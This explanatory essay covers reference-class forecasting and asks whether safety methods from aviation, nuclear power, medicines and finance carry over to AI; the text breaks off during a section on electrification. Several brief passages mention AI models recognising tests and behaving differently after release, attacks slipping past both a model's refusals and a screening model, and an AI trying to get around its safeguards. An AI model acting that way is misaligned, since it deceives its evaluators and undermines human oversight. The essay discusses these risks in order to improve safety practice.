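# When reference classes from ordinary industries fit AI risk and when they mislead

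## What is a reference class, and how is it used in arguments about AI?

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can inform a forecast about it. An essay for policymakers, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, gives the example of car insurance. To estimate how likely a new customer is to crash, an insurer looks at the accident records of other drivers in the same city, and may narrow the group by age or type of car. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class, which here is the share of those drivers who crashed.

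People who estimate or regulate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with past cases. Some look to ordinary industries, meaning established and regulated ones with long safety records, such as aviation, nuclear power, medicines and finance. Others look to earlier technologies such as electricity or the internet. Those who make the novelty argument hold that some feature of AI makes both kinds of record a poor guide. Much of the disagreement is about which past cases are similar to AI, and for what purpose. Someone might compare AI with aviation to estimate a probability, to predict how fast effects will arrive, or to borrow safety practices, and the comparison may suit one of these purposes but not another.

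### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can have. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information.

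Scientists and writers routinely underestimate how long a project will take, even when their own earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy and explained it partly by how small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner ignores it, but with ten independent mishaps at 7% each, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Their remedy was to base the estimate on how long similar projects usually take, instead of on a list of what might go wrong.

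Forecasting from the causes and details of the case is now called the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases is called the outside view. The 1977 report called these the "internal" and "external" approaches. By 1993, Kahneman and Daniel Lovallo were using the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes encountering the difference himself. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years.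 Minutes earlier, his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast "surely a fluke", and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Taking the outside view does not require throwing away what one knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure in five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

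corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if intuition is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000. The expert thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Someone who can't tell good sellers from bad ones should forecast 4,000 for every book.

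An expert could fairly complain that this procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few real exceptions will also flag many ordinary cases by mistake, and that these mistakes are harmful in most situations. Trying to catch exceptions may still be worthwhile when missing one would do far more harm than a false alarm, and many people who worry about AI believe this is true of AI.

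### Flyvbjerg's method for construction costs

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure that governments use. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the average road project cost about 20% more than forecast, the average bridge or tunnel about 34% more and the average railway about 45% more, with no improvement over 70 years. He blames honest optimism in some cases and deliberate underestimates in others, since cities compete for funds. Forecasting directly from past outcomes is attractive partly because it corrects for both.

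His method, reference class forecasting, has three steps. The planner finds a class of past projects broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable. They then establish how those projects' outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. For roads, Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed projects, of which 80% overran their budgets by no more than 32%. So a planner who estimates a motorway at £100 million, and will accept a 20% risk of overspending, should budget £132 million.

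Britain's Department for Transport adopted such uplifts in 2004, and their first recorded use came that October. The promoter of a second tram line in Edinburgh had estimated its cost at about £320 million, a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers working for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail uplifts to the base cost. They found that the project would need a budget of £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within it, and £357 million for even a 50% chance.

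*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues of 61 articles on the method, describes how it spread. Britain made it compulsory for new government-sponsored transport proposals, Denmark soon followed, and several other governments have used it on individual projects. Some critics covered in the review attribute overruns to complexity and ordinary error more than to bias, and some object that the method adjusts the total without finding out why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use the term "uniqueness bias" for the habit of dismissing past cases because "our project is different." The novelty argument about AI has the same form, which is a reason to examine it closely but does not refute it, since some projects are different.

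Flyvbjerg notes two limits of the outside view. It may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and the right reference class is harder to choose when a project introduces an unfamiliar technology. He expects the method to help most when a project is new to the people building it but uses well-known techniques. Most construction projects fit that description, but advanced AI is unfamiliar to everyone.

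### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that any single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. The Victorian logician John Venn raised it in *The Logic of Chance* with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption (tuberculosis). Records of Englishmen aged fifty give one estimate of his chance of living to sixty-one, and records of people with consumption give another. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice is sensible but soon stops helping, because narrow classes contain few cases and two of them can overlap without either containing the other.

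Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a relative frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also arise for the rival theories, including subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by calling a probability a personal estimate.

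Flyvbjerg's figures can be used to estimate how likely a project is to overspend. Suppose a city plans a guided busway, where a track or kerb steers the buses. It estimates the cost at £100 million and budgets £132 million to be safe. The British categories put guided buses "on wheels" under roads and those "on tracks" under rail, so a busway with features of both could reasonably go under either.

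- If it counts as a road, the chance of a bill above £132 million is 20%, because one road project in five overran by more than 32%.
- If it counts as rail, the chance is at least 50%, because half of the rail projects overran by more than 40%.

Both calculations are for the same busway. More data on roads or railways would make each figure more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose between them. A class of only guided busways would be a closer match, but it might well be too small to yield a distribution.

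The most obvious reference class may not be the best one. Collins's *The outside view* quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a company planning a plant to make olefins, a family of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. Chemical plants of any sort that used new processing technologies may be a better guide than the natural class, existing olefin plants, because the newness of the process may matter more than the product. Similarly, someone could compare an AI system that reads medical scans with other medical devices or with other newly introduced software.

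The best-known example from forecasting research concerns Greece, which seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever left. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, replied that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. These classes only partly overlap, although he presents them as successively narrower. Britain later withdrew from the European Union without converting any currency, and Argentina forcibly converted dollar deposits into pesos in 2002 without leaving a currency union. Choosing the narrowest class therefore doesn't settle which one to use, and a forecaster would do better to compare the base rates for all three.

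People have long disagreed about whether this makes an unprecedented event forecastable. In a chapter on forecasting geopolitical events, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt that a unique event can have a probability at all, while others think that every event is unique in some way and that everything depends on how one defines the class. Even Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were "essentially unique", such as predicting the date by which medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia.

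### Keeping score

Once outcomes are known, forecasters can check which methods of choosing a reference class have worked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the form now common for yes-or-no questions, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

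Studies report Brier scores on two scales, so comparing scores requires knowing which scale each study used. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so the 70% forecast on the rainy day would score 0.09 for "rain" plus (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for "no rain", or 0.18 in all. His version runs from 0 to 2, and the common modern one runs from 0 to 1. On yes-or-no questions, a score on the older scale is exactly double the modern score.

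Brier also showed how to use a base rate as a benchmark. In his sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The difference measures what the forecaster knew about particular days beyond the general frequency of rain.

### Reference classes and analogies

Many comparisons in the AI debate are analogies rather than reference classes. A reference class contains many cases, including the ones where nothing went wrong, so it can be used to estimate how often something happens. An analogy draws a lesson from one case or a few. Someone warning AI companies against switching off safeguards for convenience might use the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in which operators ran a test with safety systems disabled, as an analogy. But nobody can estimate the probability of a reactor accident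 from Chernobyl alone. That requires a reference class, such as the full operating history of the world's reactors, including the years without accidents.

People also tend to draw analogies from the cases that come to mind, which are seldom typical. Collins cites a study of private equity investors in which the outside view did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. But unlike a table of frequencies, a single accident can reveal a way of failing that nobody had thought of.

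### Three uses of a comparison

Estimating a probability is the most demanding use of a reference class. Some forecasters have used the record of animal extinctions as a reference class for human extinction caused by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this and argues that AI extinction has no reference class. It also gives a useful general test: the more closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one, the better the forecast. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses, fairly close for car accidents and weaker for geopolitical crises.

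People also use comparisons to predict how quickly a technology will be adopted. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so someone might infer that firms will take about as long to reorganise around AI. That inference works only if similar obstacles slow adoption in both cases, such as the cost of new equipment or the need to retrain staff, and it hardly matters whether electricity was dangerous.

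Arguments about AI can also borrow a safety practice from another industry. For example, a regulator might propose that AI developers release a system to small groups before the general public, as drug companies test a medicine on a few volunteers before larger trials. This requires that harm appear in the small group early enough for someone to stop the wider release, but it doesn't require a base rate.

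A comparison can therefore be useful for one task and not for another. The share of approved medicines that later prove harmful can't be used to estimate the share of AI systems that will, because drugs and software fail for different reasons, but staged testing might still suit both. Construction records, by contrast, give planners a good idea of how much a railway will overrun, but critics in Cantarelli and colleagues' review complain that the records give little idea of why.

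Kahneman and Tversky found that how well a reference class fits a project can depend on which quantity is being forecast. Nobody can sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different technologies. Their percentage overruns are easier to compare because they depend on how realistic the planners were, which varies in much the same way across fields. An AI company building a data centre can use the record of large construction projects to forecast the building's cost, but not to forecast what the AI systems inside it will do.

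## What do the safety methods of regulated industries assume about a hazard?

Borrowing a safety practice from another industry does not require a base rate, but the practice only works if the new hazard behaves enough like the old one. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and finance each have a main method for keeping harm rare. People in those industries seldom state the conditions their method depends on, because those conditions usually hold there. Anyone applying one of these methods to AI has to check its conditions one by one.

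### Aviation

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and sort them by severity. American and European regulators limit how often failures at each level may happen. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few of the people on board, and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which could destroy the aircraft. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

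The one-in-a-billion limit came from a base rate. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them.

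Nobody can check the limit by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from tests and from use in earlier aircraft. The result applies only to the design they analysed, so a manufacturer must seek approval again after a significant change.

Even in aviation, this calculation leaves out software. A valve wears out more or less at random, but a programming error gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions occur. Regulators therefore set no failure rate for software and look instead at how the manufacturer developed it. For the most critical software, engineers have to show which requirement each piece of code serves and test it against that requirement. A language model has no such record linking its parts to requirements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk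 Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers "grow" a model from data and computing power and have no complete blueprint of its internal logic.

A good record can also mislead when a part moves to a new setting. When Boeing added an automatic flight-control system to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MAX version had key differences, which pilots did not know about. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's track record was real, but it came from the wrong reference class. AI developers often face this problem because customers use the same model in ways the developer never tested.

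### Learning from accidents and near misses

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimate that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a fall of about 97% in the death rate. Better engines and navigation explain some of this, as does the industry's habit of investigating what went wrong and sharing the findings widely.

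In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's. Regulators soon required large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the ground is too close. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from the whole industry. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

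In the late 1990s the US government and the airlines began pooling safety data to find the most common causes of fatal crashes and agree on remedies. The Federal Aviation Administration says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the fall partly to this joint programme and partly to new aircraft and regulations.

Accident investigation works when the industry can survive its accidents, when evidence remains, and when a fix can reach every aircraft of the same type. AI meets some of these conditions, since a developer can keep a full log of what a system did and update a hosted model for all its users at once. Finding out why the system did it is much harder, and the logs belong to the company. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but AI has no confidential near-miss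 reporting scheme on the scale of NASA's.

### Nuclear power

The world has only about 400 power reactors, and serious accidents are rare, so the nuclear industry can't rely on crashes to teach it what might go wrong. Its main tool is probabilistic risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues trace its first systematic use to the Reactor Safety Study, an American project of 1975. Engineers follow four steps:

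1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safeguard works.
3. For each safeguard they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the safeguard's failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each branch, and add up the branches that end in damage to the reactor core.

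Later stages estimate whether radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. The method gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where several equipment faults and human errors combined. Older methods had struggled to predict such combinations.

A fault tree links a failure to its possible causes through AND gates, which require every cause to occur, and OR gates, which require only one. If a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps and needs only one of them, it loses emergency cooling only when both fail, so an AND gate joins the two pump failures. If each pump fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

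Now suppose that 1% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood, or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers call this common-cause failure: several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. If p is the failure rate of one pump and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.00001 and β = 0.01, the first term is one in 10 million and the second is about one in 10 billion. The pumps fail together about once in 10 million demands, 1,000 times as often as in the first calculation. Almost all of these joint failures come from the 1% of pump failures that have a shared cause.

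Adding a third pump of the same kind would barely help, because the flood would stop it too. Making every pump ten times as reliable would make joint failures ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the pumps failed independently. It may be better to spend the money on a different kind of pump, placed on higher ground and maintained by a separate crew.

At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Multiplying 12 failure rates together as if they were independent would have put the chance of this near zero. Kroll and colleagues criticise the same habit in other industries, where organisations often multiply a series of low failure rates, some taken directly from the manufacturer, and then ignore the risk because the result is so small. They also point out that some accidents happen when every component works as designed, and that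 a fault tree built from component failures can miss these.

Besides using probabilities, nuclear regulators require operators to show that a plant would survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely. One test assumes that a major cooling pipe breaks and that the most damaging single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The plant passes only if its emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core. Engineers can show this because the physics of heat and water is well understood. AI developers have no equivalent theory for predicting how a model will respond to a situation nobody has tried.

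AI safeguards are also likely to share causes of failure. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and use a second model to screen its answers. If the two learned from similar data, wording that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Attackers add to the risk because, unlike mechanical faults in a pump, they learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone sending phishing emails who uses the failure of the first 100 to design the 101st. An AI system that was trying to get around its safeguards would be another shared cause of failure.

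### Medicines

Drug companies test substances on people because nobody can reliably predict a drug's effects from its chemistry. In this respect medicines are a closer match for AI than reactors are. After laboratory and animal studies, a company typically gives a new drug to between 20 and 100 volunteers, mainly to look for obvious harm and find a safe dose. If that goes well, it tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and then on perhaps 300 to 3,000, usually in comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects.

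Monitoring a drug after sale matters because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it could still harm 1,000 of them. Trials can also miss harms that take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after selling it for five years to about 80 million people, because a longer trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

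The arithmetic works because every patient takes the same compound and one patient's reaction doesn't affect another's. Running a million test conversations costs far less than recruiting 3,000 patients, so AI developers can easily measure everyday errors. But the tests have to resemble real use and, unlike a patient's liver, an AI model may detect that it is being tested.

Drug safety also depends on someone noticing harm after sale and being able to stop it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, drawing lessons from drug-safety monitoring and other schemes. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none is adequate when a highly capable, uncooperative state runs the AI. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, much as Merck stopped selling Vioxx, but it can't recall copies that others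 have downloaded.

### Finance

Banks hold capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In a stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession, use models to estimate how much each bank would lose, and compare the capital that would remain with a minimum. In 2025 the US Federal Reserve imagined unemployment of 10% and a 33% fall in house prices. The 22 banks tested were projected to lose about $550 billion in total, and all of them stayed above the minimum. Supervisors have to imagine a recession that is severe enough, but they don't need to know how likely it is.

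Banks use models to price loans and measure risk, and supervisors treat errors in those models as a danger in their own right. In guidance from 2011, American supervisors told banks to keep a list of their models, have people who did not build them challenge their assumptions, and compare predictions with outcomes. Trading models can be checked against outcomes every day. A common kind predicts the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed that figure two or three times. Under international banking rules, ten or more such losses create a presumption that the model is faulty.

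A model can pass this check for years and still fail in a crisis. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that its funds were seeing moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If the model had been right, even one such day would have been extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe. The mortgage securities that collapsed soon afterwards had a common-cause problem. Their designers had underestimated the chance that borrowers in different cities would default together, and then house prices fell across the country.

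Kroll and colleagues add that new financial products gave people a reason to understate risk and a way to do it. Finance is more like AI than most engineering is, because in both fields the hazard includes people who study the rules and react to them. But AI has nothing that works like capital, which a supervisor can set at the number of dollars a bank needs to survive a given loss. Nobody can say what reserve would absorb the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

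### Proposals to carry these methods over to AI

In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, David Robinson explained why he had quit OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports his argument that leading AI companies should operate like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

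The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, turns this into a call for regulation. But the passages that news reports quote are about how companies should work, and *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the former employee blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The difference matters because a company can add layers of checking right away, while a nuclear-style licence would require a regulator to decide what counts as safe enough.

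Robinson also raised a problem for his own comparison with nuclear plants. According to a Taiwanese report, Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently after release. He added that the industry can't yet define alignment, its term for training AI to respect human values. A nuclear operator, by contrast, knows what core temperature is safe and can measure it reliably. Extra layers of protection can still catch human mistakes, which were Robinson's main concern.

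Touzet and colleagues set out what a nuclear-style system for AI might look like. Developers would map the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance before allowing release. At present, developers mostly publish scores for what their models can do. Such scores are an input to a risk estimate, since knowing that a model can write a convincing phishing email doesn't tell us how many criminals will use it or what they will steal. One scheme that Touzet and colleagues review uses this formula:

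P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The probabilities can be multiplied here even though the events are connected, because each one assumes that the previous step has happened. They are hard to estimate because there are few past cases to count, so researchers ask experts. In one study, researchers showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly hard tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This is a reasonable way to make judgements explicit, but the resulting numbers have less evidence behind them than failure rates from thousands of pumps.

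Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five fields combine probabilities with pass/fail requirements. They want the same for AI, but accept that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees that they meet pass/fail requirements. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI designs. Until such designs exist, regulators could copy only the probabilistic half of the nuclear approach.

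Kroll and colleagues also want to apply existing safety methods to AI, but different ones. They reject the idea that AI is so alien that safety engineering must start from scratch. They argue that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger came from rushed work, bad incentives and warnings that never reached the right people, all of which are common in technology companies. They recommend senior safety roles, rewards for people who are relentlessly critical, and honest reviews after near misses. This seems right about AI companies, which have deadlines like any other organisation. It is less helpful on what the systems themselves might do. Kroll and colleagues largely set that question aside, because they reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself and of hypothetical future inventions.

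Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow mainly from financial auditing and product testing. They want independent experts with access to confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI companies, and a separate body to supervise these experts, as one does for the auditors of American public companies. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is their recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, similarly point to clinical trials and aviation, where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information more reliable than private incentives would.

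Auditing doesn't assume a fixed design, so in that respect it suits AI better than certification does. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its software and users change their behaviour. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management, and continuously monitor systems that change quickly.

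### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Nuclear technology is the comparison that researchers have examined most closely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and followed up their reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendations for AI. That left 43, which fall into four problem areas:

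- **Early development.** These works study the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, and concludes that an AI company could not count on secrecy to buy it time for safety work at the last minute.
- **International security.** Several authors adapt ideas about deterrence. One group suggests that rival powers might hold back from seeking dominance through AI if each could sabotage the other's systems.
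- **International institutions.** Many proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Some would track advanced chips in the way that inspectors track uranium.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These works look at how governments regulate nuclear plants, along with aviation, medicines and finance. They propose that developers prove their risks are below a set limit, decide in advance which incidents they must report, and carry insurance for very large accidents.

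Only the last group is mainly about nuclear power as an ordinary industry. The others deal largely with weapons and rivalry between states, so someone who says AI is "like nuclear" could mean either of two quite different comparisons.

The works also record many objections to the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. Inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. Governments had seen Hiroshima when they began to negotiate over nuclear weapons, but they do not agree to the same degree about the dangers of AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also had trouble enforcing its rules. Some authors object to the method as well, because nobody can rerun nuclear history to see which policies made the difference. Mauricio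 Baker, however, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips.

Hatz mainly finds that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for situations such as arms races and deterrence. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Researchers can also draw warnings from the analogy, including from the differences themselves. For example, working out why inspectors could not count AI models as they count warheads has led several authors to focus on chips instead.

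This is persuasive only up to a point, because Hatz selected works that had already drawn lessons from the nuclear case, so the review was unlikely to find the comparison useless. The review also describes how authors use the analogy without testing whether their advice works. An analogy can help people think of a safeguard, but whether that safeguard would work on AI depends on the assumptions below.

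### Which assumptions do current AI systems meet?

The table's last column refers to large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. A system that does one job, such as reading one kind of scan, meets more of the assumptions.

| Industry | What the method needs | Do current AI systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A fixed design that stays as the regulator approved it | Partly. A developer can freeze a model, but its software and uses keep changing |
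| Aviation | Parts with known failure rates | Yes for computer hardware, no for the model's own errors |
| Aviation | Accidents that investigators can explain and the industry can survive | Partly. Logs show what happened but seldom why, and the worst harms might leave no second chance |
| Nuclear power | A fairly complete list of ways an accident could start | Partly. Developers can list known kinds of misuse, but not everything a general-purpose system might do |
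| Nuclear power | Independent safeguards, or a good estimate of how often they fail together | Rarely. Safeguards built from similar models can share weaknesses, and attackers look for them |
| Nuclear power | Physical laws that support pass/fail guarantees | No |
| Medicines | Many comparable trials | Yes for everyday errors, no for rare and very large harms |
| Medicines | The same behaviour in trials as in use | Not reliably, since models can sometimes recognise a test |
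| Medicines | A seller who can detect harm and withdraw the product | Mostly for models on the developer's servers, no for downloaded copies |
| Finance | Frequent outcomes to check predictions against | Yes for routine tasks, no for catastrophes |
| Finance | Losses that supervisors can measure and a reserve can absorb | Only for some commercial losses |

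## Will AI spread as slowly as electricity, cars and the internet did?

The best-known forecast of how fast AI will change the economy is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their reference class is general-purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy, such as electricity, computers and the internet. Those took decades to change how people work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They call AI "normal" but still put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They describe slow change as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

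*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the same two authors, denies that AI extinction has a reference class. The two positions are compatible, because the past could be a fair guide to how quickly firms reorganise but useless for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### The argument for a slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often group together as "progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products into use, which may require firms to reorganize and governments to change their laws. A laboratory can make a sudden advance, but it benefits or harms people only once someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if research speeds up without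 limit.

They argue that diffusion is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 ways organisations use statistics to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still used simple, decades-old formulas, partly because it is hard to foresee how a more complex model will fail. The software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was an excellent sign of sepsis in old patient records only because the doctor had already suspected it.

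Elsewhere, the speed of adoption depends on organisations. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company, so each industry has to learn by trial and error. The trials have to run more slowly when errors can do serious damage. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't put unsafe cars on public roads.

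The last step in the argument is that AI will be easier to control if adoption takes decades, because regulators will have time to write rules and firms can give a system more responsibility as it proves reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI, using audits, live monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They also expect careless companies to lose out, as happened in self-driving cars, where Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

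Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where the outcome for safety was worse. Critics blame the companies' recommendation systems for many harms, and regulators acted slowly, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused any particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their reference class therefore includes both good and bad outcomes for safety, and slow adoption alone doesn't determine which one a given use of AI will have.

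### How long the earlier technologies took

The central historical case is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who wrote that the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, a little over half in 1919 and about four fifths in 1929.

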